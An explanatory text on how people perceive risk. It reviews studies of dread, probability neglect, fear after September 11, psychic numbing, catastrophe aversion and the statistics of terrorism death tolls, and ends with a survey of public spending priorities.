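Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped eight who had not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. The ranking of the hazards by risk had changed little in 35 years. The rank correlation between the old and new risk ratings was 0.83, and handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top.

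The two factors also reappeared, but their composition had changed. The table shows the loadings in both studies. A negative loading means that hazards that score high on the factor tend towards the opposite end of the scale.

| Scale | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
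| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Share of variation | 59% | 47% | 21% | 37% |

In 1978 the second factor mainly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal, and gut-level dread loaded slightly more on the first factor than on the second. By 2013 the second factor also included lack of control and, to a lesser extent, involuntariness, as in Slovic's later description. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither sample was large enough for a proper statistical comparison. They suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread while better knowledge weakened the unknown factor, but they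 did not test either idea.

Nuclear power had fallen from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the 30 items, but people still dreaded it. The next table compares its average 2013 ratings with those of five other items.

| Item | Perceived risk | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
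| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Commercial aviation ranked second on the dread factor, yet people rated it less risky than driving or smoking, so dread evidently does not override everything people know about a hazard. Together the two factors accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk, and people gave higher risk scores to hazards they understood better. This contradicts the common idea that unfamiliar hazards always seem riskier, although the least understood items on this list included food colouring and preservatives, which few people consider deadly.

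Perceived risk also did not consistently predict how much safer people wanted things to be. Participants said how much safer each item would have to become before its risk was acceptable. In 1978, the items rated riskier were generally the ones people most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, considered that risk about acceptable. The answers were erratic because there were so few participants (one group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer), but they are a reason not to treat a high risk rating as a demand for government action.

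### Averages and individuals

The main criticism of the method is that it relies on averages. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that correlations between average ratings greatly overstate how well dread predicts any one person's ratings. Averaging cancels out the differences between people, which a theory of individual psychology should explain.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let w be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between hazards on which people agree, and let r be the correlation between the shared parts of the dread and risk ratings. If individual deviations on the two scales are unrelated, then:

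correlation for one person's ratings = r × w

correlation for the averages of n people = r × w ÷ (w + (1 − w)/n)

With r = 0.8, w = 0.3 and n = 75, the correlation is 0.78 for the averages but only 0.24 for one person's ratings. Squaring these figures shows that dread explains 60 percent of the variation in the averages and 6 percent of the variation in an individual's ratings. The value of w is only illustrative, but low agreement is realistic. Agreement among Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants was 0.28 for dread and 0.37 for perceived risk, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Dread would predict individual ratings better than in this example if people who felt more dread of a hazard also rated it as riskier.

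Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averages lose detail and probably make individuals look more consistent than they are, but defend using them to get a broad view of many hazards and to compare their results with those from 1978. Averages are suitable for studying why a society treats nuclear power differently from driving, but not for predicting which of two neighbours will be more afraid of a reactor.

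Neither kind of correlation shows that dread causes high risk ratings. People may say they dread nuclear power because they already consider it very risky. Researchers have to alter people's feelings to find out whether those feelings affect their judgments.

### Feelings and probability

Most theories of choice assume that people combine how good or bad each outcome would be with how likely it is. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that emotions at the moment of choice can also drive behaviour directly, even against a person's own assessment of the odds. A related idea is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a hazard by whether it gives them a good or bad feeling. It predicts that people told about a technology's benefits will think it less risky, even though they have learned nothing about its risks, and experiments have found this.

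Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their 30 items. That is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because different people rated the risks and the benefits. A link between each person's own judgments of risk and benefit could easily disappear in such a comparison.

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested whether strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance and $10 for a 99 percent chance. When the shock was replaced with a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance as to avoid a 1 percent chance.

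Dividing each payment by the probability, as in calculating a VSL, shows how odd the answers are. Paying $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock implies a value of $700 per shock avoided, while paying $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance implies about $10. However, each person saw only one of the two probabilities, so they could not compare them. The shocks were also imaginary, and some people may have been paying to avoid the unpleasant experiment altogether.

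Rottenstreich and Hsee also offered choices between prizes. People preferred money to a more emotionally appealing prize when they were certain to get either, but preferred the appealing prize when the chance of winning was low. Klein and colleagues (2018) did not reproduce this result in *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 psychological findings, each in about half of its samples, with a total of 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. According to the page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's database of replications, the prize experiment produced a very small effect in the opposite direction. The replication appears to have covered only the prizes, so it does not directly refute the shock result, but it weakens the theory behind both.

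### Probability neglect and terrorism

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein based an argument about terrorism and probability neglect on this kind of evidence. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue that a vivid threat arouses strong emotion, which draws attention to the outcome and away from its probability. People will then pay nearly as much to remove a tiny risk as a much larger one. Because most terrible events are rare, people usually take too much precaution, and governments do too because voters demand a response. For the same reason, people can take too little precaution when a risk is high and a measure would reduce it without removing it.

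Law students in their own experiment said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The table shows the Harvard results, with the number of students in the last column.

| Risk and description | Mean payment | Median payment | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, plain | $241 | $100 | 20 |
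| 1 in 1,000,000, plain | $59 | $25 | 19 |
| 1 in 100,000, vivid | $250 | $100 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000, vivid | $211 | $200 | 15 |

When the risk was ten times as large, the average payment was four times as high among students given the plain description, but less than a fifth higher among those given the vivid one. An earlier version of the study at the University of Chicago had similar results. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. Payments were not proportional to the risk even with the plain description, so emotion can explain only part of the insensitivity.

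Other experiments they describe are more closely related to terrorism. In one, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which would include terrorism. In another, people reacted much more strongly to radiation from nuclear waste than to an equal risk from radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements. The gap between the two reactions was almost as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein attribute this gap to outrage at a risk that someone else has imposed, but note that people might instead want compensation for the outrage itself.

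The argument is harder to apply to terrorism because nobody can tell the public the odds of another September 11, as experimenters can tell students the odds of getting cancer. A person who demands expensive precautions may be ignoring the probability, or may think it is much higher than an analyst does. Researchers cannot tell which from willingness to pay unless they also ask people what they think the probability is.

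Zeckhauser and Sunstein also acknowledge that reassurance has value. They compare airport screening to mounted police, who may catch fewer criminals than patrol cars but calm residents with the sound of their horses' hooves. If fear is itself a harm, a measure that reduces it does some good even when it makes no one safer.

### Fear and anger after September 11

The attacks allowed researchers to study emotion about a real threat in a national sample. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) analysed answers from 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. The team first contacted its sample nine days after the attacks, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. They ran the main experiment in November 2001.

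*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) uses the same survey and describes its procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an anger, fear or sadness group. The anger group wrote about what made them angriest about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording about people in an Arab country celebrating them. The fear group wrote about what frightened them and received a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism. The sadness group learned about a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that each of eight events would happen to them in the next 12 months. Five involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine, such as catching flu.

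Compared with anger, fear raised people's risk estimates and the number of precautions they planned to take. People who were already more fearful or angrier showed the same pattern. Vedantam (2003) reported in *More Afraid Than We Should Be* that the emotions also affected policy views. Fearful people tended to favour better relations with the Muslim world, while angry people tended to favour measures such as deporting foreigners without valid visas.

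Random assignment rules out the possibility that people who expected more attacks were simply more frightened to begin with. But without a neutral group, the design cannot show whether fear raised the estimates, anger lowered them, or both. The warning about anthrax also gave people a reason to expect an attack, which the footage of a celebration did not, so the content of the materials could have affected the estimates as well as the emotion. However, ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that fear also affected estimates of risks unrelated to terrorism, which information about anthrax would not explain.

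The opposite effects of fear and anger are a problem for a simple version of the affect heuristic, since both are bad feelings. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, had already found that angry people's risk estimates resembled those of happy people more than those of fearful people. Their explanation was that anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, while fear comes with a lack of both. This is consistent with the research on dread, which also includes a feeling of lacking control.

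Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and Lerner and colleagues attributed 60 to 80 percent of the difference to emotion. Fischhoff and colleagues, however, found that gender did not predict any of the three emotions. They measured emotion by asking people how they had felt during the writing task and the recordings, which may not reflect how they had felt in the weeks before.

### Distance from the World Trade Center

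The lists of causes of death described earlier left out terrorism, but the same survey gives some of the few available figures on whether people overestimate its risk. On average, respondents put their own chance of being hurt in an attack in the next year at about 20 percent, and the average American's at 48 percent. These figures cannot both be right, because in a representative sample the average personal risk should equal the average American's risk. In a country of about 285 million people, a 20 percent risk would mean about 156,000 people hurt every day, which is more than Lerner suggested when she told the *Washington Post* that it would require a September 11 "every day and then some".

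Some of this apparent error may come from how people use percentages. Many respondents answered exactly 50 percent, which Fischhoff and colleagues think may often mean "I don't know" rather than an even chance. The table compares people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center with those further away.

| Estimated chance in the next 12 months | Within 100 miles, mean | Further away, mean |
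|---|---|---|
| Being hurt in a terror attack | 30.6% | 19.7% |
| Having trouble sleeping because of terrorism | 26.0% | 23.3% |
| Travelling less than usual | 41.3% | 33.5% |
| Screening mail for suspicious items | 71.0% | 52.3% |
| Taking antibiotics against anthrax | 27.1% | 21.9% |

Asked the chance that they would be hurt in an attack, 43.6 percent of those living nearby answered 50 percent, compared with 19.9 percent of the others. Leaving out these answers reduces the means to about 16 and 12 percent, so much of the gap between the two groups comes from how often people answered 50. The remaining estimates are far too high. Americans overestimated their personal risk in November 2001, but the headline figure probably overstates by how much.

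Living nearby was also only weakly correlated with the average estimate for the five terrorism items (0.10, or about 1 percent of the variation), and it had no clear relationship with the routine risks. The correlation with the terrorism items appeared among men, adults, white respondents and Republicans, but not among women, teenagers, other ethnic groups or non-Republicans. The most striking correlation, 0.58, came from just 27 middle-aged Republican men. With so many subgroups to compare, some large correlations were likely to appear by chance.

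This comparison cannot show that being close to the attacks changed anyone's judgment, because people were not randomly assigned to live near New York. Residents may also have had good reason to expect another attack there. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore do not say which group judged the risk better on the information it had. The lower estimates did prove more accurate, because no major attack followed in the next year.

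How long such fear lasts is less certain. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) describes simulations, based partly on surveys, in which fear rises quickly after a terrorist attack and subsides slowly. But when Fischhoff's team questioned about two-thirds of its sample again in late 2002, their estimates of terrorism risk had fallen substantially. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) found that the changes were consistent with the experiences people reported having in the meantime. Respondents also remembered their earlier estimates as lower than they had been.

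## How concern changes with the number who die together

The research on dread suggests that hazards capable of killing many people at once cause special alarm, but other experiments suggest that people care less about each death as the number of deaths grows. The first finding implies that 3,000 deaths in one morning would draw more concern than 3,000 scattered over a year, while the second implies that they would draw less.

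Psychologists call the weakening of concern per death psychic numbing. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite tendency, in which deaths have more weight when they happen together. One formula can represent either:

weight of an event = N^a

An event that kills N people is given a weight of N^a, so a single death has a weight of 1. The weight per death is N^a divided by N. It rises with N if a is above 1, which represents catastrophe aversion, and falls if a is below 1, which represents numbing.

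| Exponent | Weight of 3,000 deaths together | Weight per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 600 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | about 14,900 | 5 |

The exponent also affects choices between risks. Suppose one power station kills three people a year in separate accidents, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 3,000. Both kill three people a year on average. A regulator using an exponent of 1.2 would rate the second station about five times as bad as the first, but one using an exponent of 0.8 would rate it about a fifth as bad.

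### Evidence for numbing

The idea of numbing comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli. A light must become much more than twice as intense before it looks twice as bright. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked whether people respond to numbers of deaths in the same way.

The paper cites earlier experiments in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. Perceived size grew in proportion to the death toll raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. (The paper gives about three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5.) When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which gives each death almost equal weight.

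An exponent below 1 also implies that saving a fixed number of people seems less valuable in a larger disaster. With an exponent of 0.8, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 is worth more than twice as much as cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments.

In the first study, 54 students imagined they were officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these programmes with a transport or an employment programme rather than with each other, and the small-camp programme did better. When the researchers later asked them to compare the two camps directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent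 preferred the larger camp.

In the second, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The average rating was 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would send the plane to small camps 93 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for large camps. These averages leave out the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

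Hardly any students in the first experiment mentioned riots, and only seven mentioned infection, so concern about riots or reinfection in a crowded camp probably does not explain the difference. A preference for larger percentages is a more serious alternative. The descriptions stated how much of each camp's need for water the plane would meet, an increase of 45 percentage points in a small camp but only two in a large one. Students who simply preferred the larger percentage would have given the same answers even if they felt as much concern per death in large disasters as in small ones.

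In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. For 65 percent of them, the minimum rose with the number of people the disease killed. Among these students, the median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. This could be rational, because a foundation could reasonably expect a treatment for a common disease to save more people for the same money.

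The same students then ranked three treatments whose effects were shown side by side. The treatment that saved the most people, 20,000, reduced deaths from its disease by only 7 percent, while the one that saved the fewest, 10,000, reduced deaths by 67 percent. Most students ranked the treatments by the number of people saved, and about 16 percent ranked them by the percentage reduction in deaths.

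### Replications and fading compassion

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Participants showed numbing in both repeats of the water-plane experiment. In all three repeats of the first experiment they showed the reverse, preferring the programme that saved a smaller proportion of those at risk. FORRT therefore records the replication as mixed.

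Chance could explain the original result of the first experiment, which had a small sample, but it is unlikely to explain three reversals in large samples. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the comparison procedure, people's knowledge and a preference for helping their own country may affect the result. Numbing therefore seems to depend on the task, and no single exponent describes how people value lives.

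Some researchers make the stronger claim that total concern can fall as the number of victims rises. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this fall from concern that levels off. No positive exponent can represent a fall, because N^a always increases with N. Slovic argues in *Valuing life* (2024) that people strongly protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but that the same life loses its value when many others are also in danger. Much of the evidence concerns donations and single named victims, which raises questions about identity and sympathy.

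### Catastrophe aversion and signals

People who assess the risks of technology have often assumed that one large accident is worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reviewed proposals to represent this by raising the number of deaths in an accident to a power greater than 1. They concluded that the evidence did not justify using any function of the number of deaths alone, partly because an accident can also signal future trouble.

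The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but many people took it as evidence that reactors were less safe than they had thought. A train crash that kills 30 people may cause less lasting alarm if the public already understands how trains crash.

Even if every death counts equally, an event can justify a strong reaction by showing that future risk may be higher than people thought. Suppose officials think there is a 90 percent chance that the annual probability of an attack killing 3,000 people is 1 in 100, and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 5. They expect an average of 87 deaths a year. If such an attack then happens, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher risk is correct rises from 10 to 69 percent, and the expected toll rises to 423 deaths a year. Over ten years, that is about 3,400 more deaths than officials expected before the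 attack, which is more than the 3,000 it killed.

One more death from heart disease hardly changes forecasts of future deaths, because officials already know roughly how many people the disease will kill. But people can also infer too much from an event that does suggest more deaths to come. After September 11, Americans' estimates of their own risk were far higher than a forecast that took the attacks into account could support.

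### The London Underground studies

A fire at King's Cross station in London killed 31 people in 1987, and London Underground later commissioned research on how much to spend on safety, including whether to place a higher value on preventing a death in a large accident than in a small one. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found no such premium.

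*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the main study, which held 30 focus groups in early 1994 with people who used both the Underground and cars. Sixty-seven percent of participants disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 20 percent agreed. Participants then chose between two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. Forty-six percent preferred to prevent the small accidents, 23 percent preferred to prevent the large ones, and 31 percent considered the schemes equally good.

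To measure the strength of these preferences, the researchers asked how many small accidents the other scheme would have to prevent to be equally good. On average, a death in a large accident had 0.98 times the weight of a death in a small one. The researchers later rejected this way of averaging because it can make each kind of death appear to outweigh the other. If half of a group gives large-accident deaths double weight and the other half gives them half weight, the average ratio is 1.25 whichever way the comparison is made. A method without this fault gave a weight of 0.79. If each small accident kills one person, that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.93.

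However, participants doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, because each has unusual causes. If they did not believe the two schemes would save the same number of lives, their answers reflect that doubt as well as the weight they gave the deaths.

Jones-Lee and Loomes found that people put a higher value on preventing deaths on the Underground than on the roads, but attributed the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility. The premium later fell from about 51 to 16 percent when the researchers changed their averaging method.

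British Rail assumed that large accidents deserved more spending. Its value for preventing a death, the British equivalent of the VSL, was £715,330 where passengers had substantial control over the risk, as in many single-death accidents on platforms, and £2 million where many people faced a risk they could hardly control. The higher figure came from expert judgment about dread, blame, catastrophic potential and several other factors, so it was not evidence that the number of deaths alone mattered.

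Even a recent disaster changed opinion only slightly. In a 1998 study, 20 percent of participants thought the possibility of large accidents justified giving rail safety priority over road safety. The figure was 23 percent in a study done after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people near Paddington station in London. The rail industry dropped its separate value for large accidents in 2003.

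In two 2006 surveys with about 3,000 participants in total, people gave slightly more weight to deaths in large accidents. Compared with a death in a single-fatality train accident, a death in a large collision counted 1.18 times as much, and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times as much. The British studies suggest that most people want roughly equal weight for deaths in accidents that kill dozens, but they provide little evidence about attacks that kill thousands.

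### How the question affects the answer

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked different questions. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues usually asked how valuable it was to save a fixed number of people from a larger or smaller group at risk, so participants could easily think in percentages. The British researchers asked people to compare two schemes that prevented the same number of deaths, which made equal weight an obvious answer.

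Evidence that people are more alarmed by catastrophes often comes from their ratings of whole hazards such as nuclear power. People dread these hazards for several reasons, so the ratings cannot isolate the effect of the number of deaths.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as one event. Someone who hears about every heart disease death separately would give each a weight of 1, but most people encounter these deaths, if at all, as an annual total. If they treat the 694,708 deaths in 2025 as one event, an exponent of 0.8 gives each death a weight of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for each death in an attack that kills 3,000 people. Numbing alone would then make a death in the attack weigh about three times as much as a death from heart disease, or about 40 times as much with the exponent of 0.32 from the war experiments.

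Numbing can therefore make a death in a catastrophe draw more concern than a death from a common disease, even though it reduces concern for both. But neither ratio is nearly large enough to explain why September 11 received thousands of times more attention per death than heart disease.

Alternatively, people may judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard about. According to a British Academy article, most fatal events kill few people, so people have heard of many small tolls and few large ones. They should therefore notice the difference between 20 and 40 deaths more than the difference between 2,020 and 2,040. The theory also predicts that sensitivity will vary between countries. In research by Olivola and Sagara, Americans and Japanese were more willing than Indians and Indonesians to risk more deaths for a chance to save everyone, instead of accepting a smaller, certain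 loss. This fits the theory, since large death tolls are less common in the United States and Japan, but the countries differ in many other ways.

### Social circles and the fear of sudden loss

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, calls a low-probability event that kills many people at once a dread risk. One evolutionary explanation for the fear of such events is that, for people who lived in small bands, the sudden loss of many members could have threatened the survival of the rest. Gigerenzer also considers lack of information and lack of control as explanations, but finds none of the three sufficient. A car passenger, for example, has little control but usually feels little fear.

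In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) drew a more precise prediction from the evolutionary explanation. Most people keep in active contact with no more than 100 to 200 others. If people are especially afraid of losing a whole social circle, fear should rise between 10 and 100 deaths but not between 100 and 1,000.

In four experiments, participants read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Each person saw only one death toll and rated their fear from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, with 83 Spanish students, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but almost identical for 100 and 1,000. The other experiments showed a similar pattern, although two had only 30 participants each. In the factory experiment, the difference between 10 and 100 deaths was 1.6 points with a standard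 error of 1.11, which is weak evidence by itself.

In two further experiments, the researchers asked participants how many deaths would cause the greatest fear, and the median answer was 100. In one of these experiments, the participants' median social circle was 77 people. Other participants rated 1,000 as a larger number than 100 and said that losing €1,000 would upset them more than losing €100, so people did not seem to be confusing large numbers.

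Galesic and Garcia-Retamero distinguish this pattern from numbing, which they think is about sympathy for strangers. They asked 90 German students about a disease in Germany or Egypt. Fear followed the predicted pattern when the deaths were in Germany, but when they were in Egypt, it was lower and did not change significantly with the number who died.

However, the link to actual social circles is weak. The size of a person's circle correlated only 0.11 with the number of deaths that person feared most, and the size of their town made no reliable difference. A disease that kills 100 people in a large city would be very unlikely to kill everyone in any one resident's circle. The participants may simply have regarded 100 deaths and 1,000 deaths each as a disaster.

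These experiments also did not compare sudden deaths with the same number spread over time, so they cannot show that people fear deaths more because they are clustered. If fear levels off at about 100 deaths, the number killed cannot explain why an attack that kills 3,000 people would be more frightening than one that kills 100.

### Population models of sudden and steady losses

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, asked whether sudden deaths might do more harm to a population than the same number of gradual deaths. Their simplest model starts with 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At each step, every young adult has one child, everyone moves up an age group and the oldest die. A sudden event kills five young adults at the first step, while a steady risk kills one at each of the first five steps. The table shows the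 resulting populations.

| Step | Population after sudden loss | Population with steady losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 39 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |

The populations end up the same size, but the one with the sudden loss is smaller in the meantime. The sudden event removes potential parents earlier, so fewer children are born. Adding the differences in size at each step gives 20, which Bodemer and colleagues report as the extra loss in "people-years." Each step represents a generation, so the loss would be far larger if counted in calendar years.

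Larger simulations generally gave the same result, including one based on the US population in 2010. The difference was greatest when children and young adults died. In the model of a small population, the difference sometimes reversed when older people died. Bodemer and colleagues conclude that a stronger fear of sudden losses is not an irrational bias.

But the result depends heavily on timing. In the simulations, all the sudden deaths happen when the steady risk begins, so most victims of the steady risk live longer than the victims of the sudden event. For example, if 100 people die at the start of a decade, they lose 450 more years of life within it than if ten people die at the start of each year. If the sudden event happens at the start of the final year instead, the victims of the steady risk lose 450 more years. If the sudden event is equally likely to happen at the start of any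 year, the expected losses are equal. One set of simulations varied when the risks began, but both risks always began at the same time.

The model therefore shows that more years of life are lost when people die earlier, but it does not show that clustering adds to the loss. In the US simulation, the sudden event also killed a fifth of an age group, far more people than any terrorist attack has killed. A society might suffer additional harm if it lost too many people at once to recover, but an attack that kills 3,000 people in a country of hundreds of millions is far too small to have that effect.

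### Heavy-tailed death tolls

Another reason to worry about large attacks applies even if every death counts equally. The number of deaths per attack has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large events account for much of the total. An attack can kill 100 times as many people as a typical one, whereas nobody is even ten times as tall as the average adult.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, examined 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the distribution was consistent with a power law:

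share of these attacks that kill at least x people = (x ÷ 10)^(−1.4)

Each doubling in size reduces the share by a factor of about 2.6. The table shows what the formula implies for attacks and deaths.

| Size of attack | Share of attacks this large | Share of all deaths they cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths | 1 in 25 | 40% |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 630 | 16% |
| At least 3,000 deaths | 1 in 2,900 | 10% |

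Years without a large attack can therefore lead analysts to underestimate the average death toll. Suppose smaller attacks kill 12 people a year and there is a 1 in 50 chance each year of an attack that kills 3,000. Attacks would then kill an average of 72 people a year. But a given decade has an 82 percent chance of containing no large attack, and an analyst who relied on such a decade would estimate 12 deaths a year, one-sixth of the true average. An analyst who relied on a decade with one large attack would estimate 312 deaths a year, more than four times the true average.

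*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average number of deaths in armed conflicts is probably at least three times the average in the historical record.

Rare terrorist attacks can kill far more people than typical ones, so concern about terrorism can be more reasonable than it seems in a quiet year, but only to a limited extent. Even if the American average since 1975 were tripled from 70 deaths a year to 210, heart disease would still kill about 3,300 times as many people.

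### The probability of an attack as large as September 11

Clauset and Woodard used this pattern to estimate how likely an attack the size of September 11 had been. They first removed September 11 from the data so that it would not influence the estimate. They repeatedly drew random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the largest ones in each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11. The estimated probability of such an attack anywhere in the world over the 40 years was about 11 to 35 percent, depending on which of several plausible curves they used.

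A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. If 1,000 attacks killed at least ten people each, the formula above gives a 29 percent chance that at least one killed 3,000 or more. With an exponent of −1.5 instead of −1.4, the chance is about 17 percent; with −1.3, it is about 45 percent. Clauset and Woodard's estimate of the exponent was uncertain by about that much, and they could not tell from the data whether a power law fit better than two other curves.

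By this estimate, an attack at least as large as September 11 was unlikely, but not extremely so, with a probability of 11 to 35 percent over 40 years. If the risk was constant, the annual chance was between 1 in 340 and 1 in 90. At 3,000 deaths per attack, that is about 9 to 32 expected deaths a year worldwide. Allowing for larger attacks under the power law would raise the upper figure to about 110. These figures exclude smaller attacks, which would add to the total.

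Clauset and Woodard also forecast that the chance of another such attack in the next decade would not differ significantly from the historical level. No attack of that size followed, but that was the most likely outcome even if their estimate was right.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past events alone, because terrorists and governments change their methods. It also criticizes Clauset and Woodard's calculation for treating attacks around the world as products of a single process. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard reply that the sizes of attacks follow a surprisingly regular pattern worldwide, so researchers can use many smaller attacks to estimate the chance of a large one.

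Later data support the pattern. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) found a power law for deaths per attack between 2002 and 2014. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) applies a power law to deaths in two recent wars but considers no other distribution, so it offers little independent support. However, a stable worldwide pattern cannot show which country the next large attack will strike, and an American deciding how much to worry needs to know the risk in the United States.

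## Who dies and who is to blame

A death toll leaves out who the victims are and who, if anyone, killed them. A passenger on a hijacked plane did nothing to cause the attack, while many people would say a lifelong smoker shares the blame for lung cancer. Such judgments could lead someone to want more spent on preventing terrorism than on reducing smoking, regardless of how many people each kills.

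The most systematic test of this idea is *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019) by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2017. He concluded that their spending priorities depended mainly on judgments about victims and the government's duties, and much less on how much harm they thought each risk caused.

### Friedman's survey of 100 risks

The list included all 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, such as cancer, falls and bicycle accidents. It also included risks that killed fewer people but could in theory kill many, such as terrorism, nuclear war and an asteroid collision.

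Respondents saw two randomly chosen risks at a time and had to pick one. Some questions asked which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, had caused more harm, was more unfair to its victims, or was more the federal government's responsibility to reduce. Others asked which could do more harm in a disastrous year, was more likely to get worse, or worried respondents more. Two questions measured priority, one about total federal spending and one about an extra $1 billion.

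A risk's score on each question is the share of its comparisons that it won:

score = comparisons won ÷ comparisons entered

Each person made 60 comparisons, so each risk entered about 400 comparisons per question. Terrorism won 80 percent of its comparisons on total spending, which gives it a priority score of 0.80. The average score is always 0.5. Unlike a rating scale, this method stops people from calling everything a top priority.

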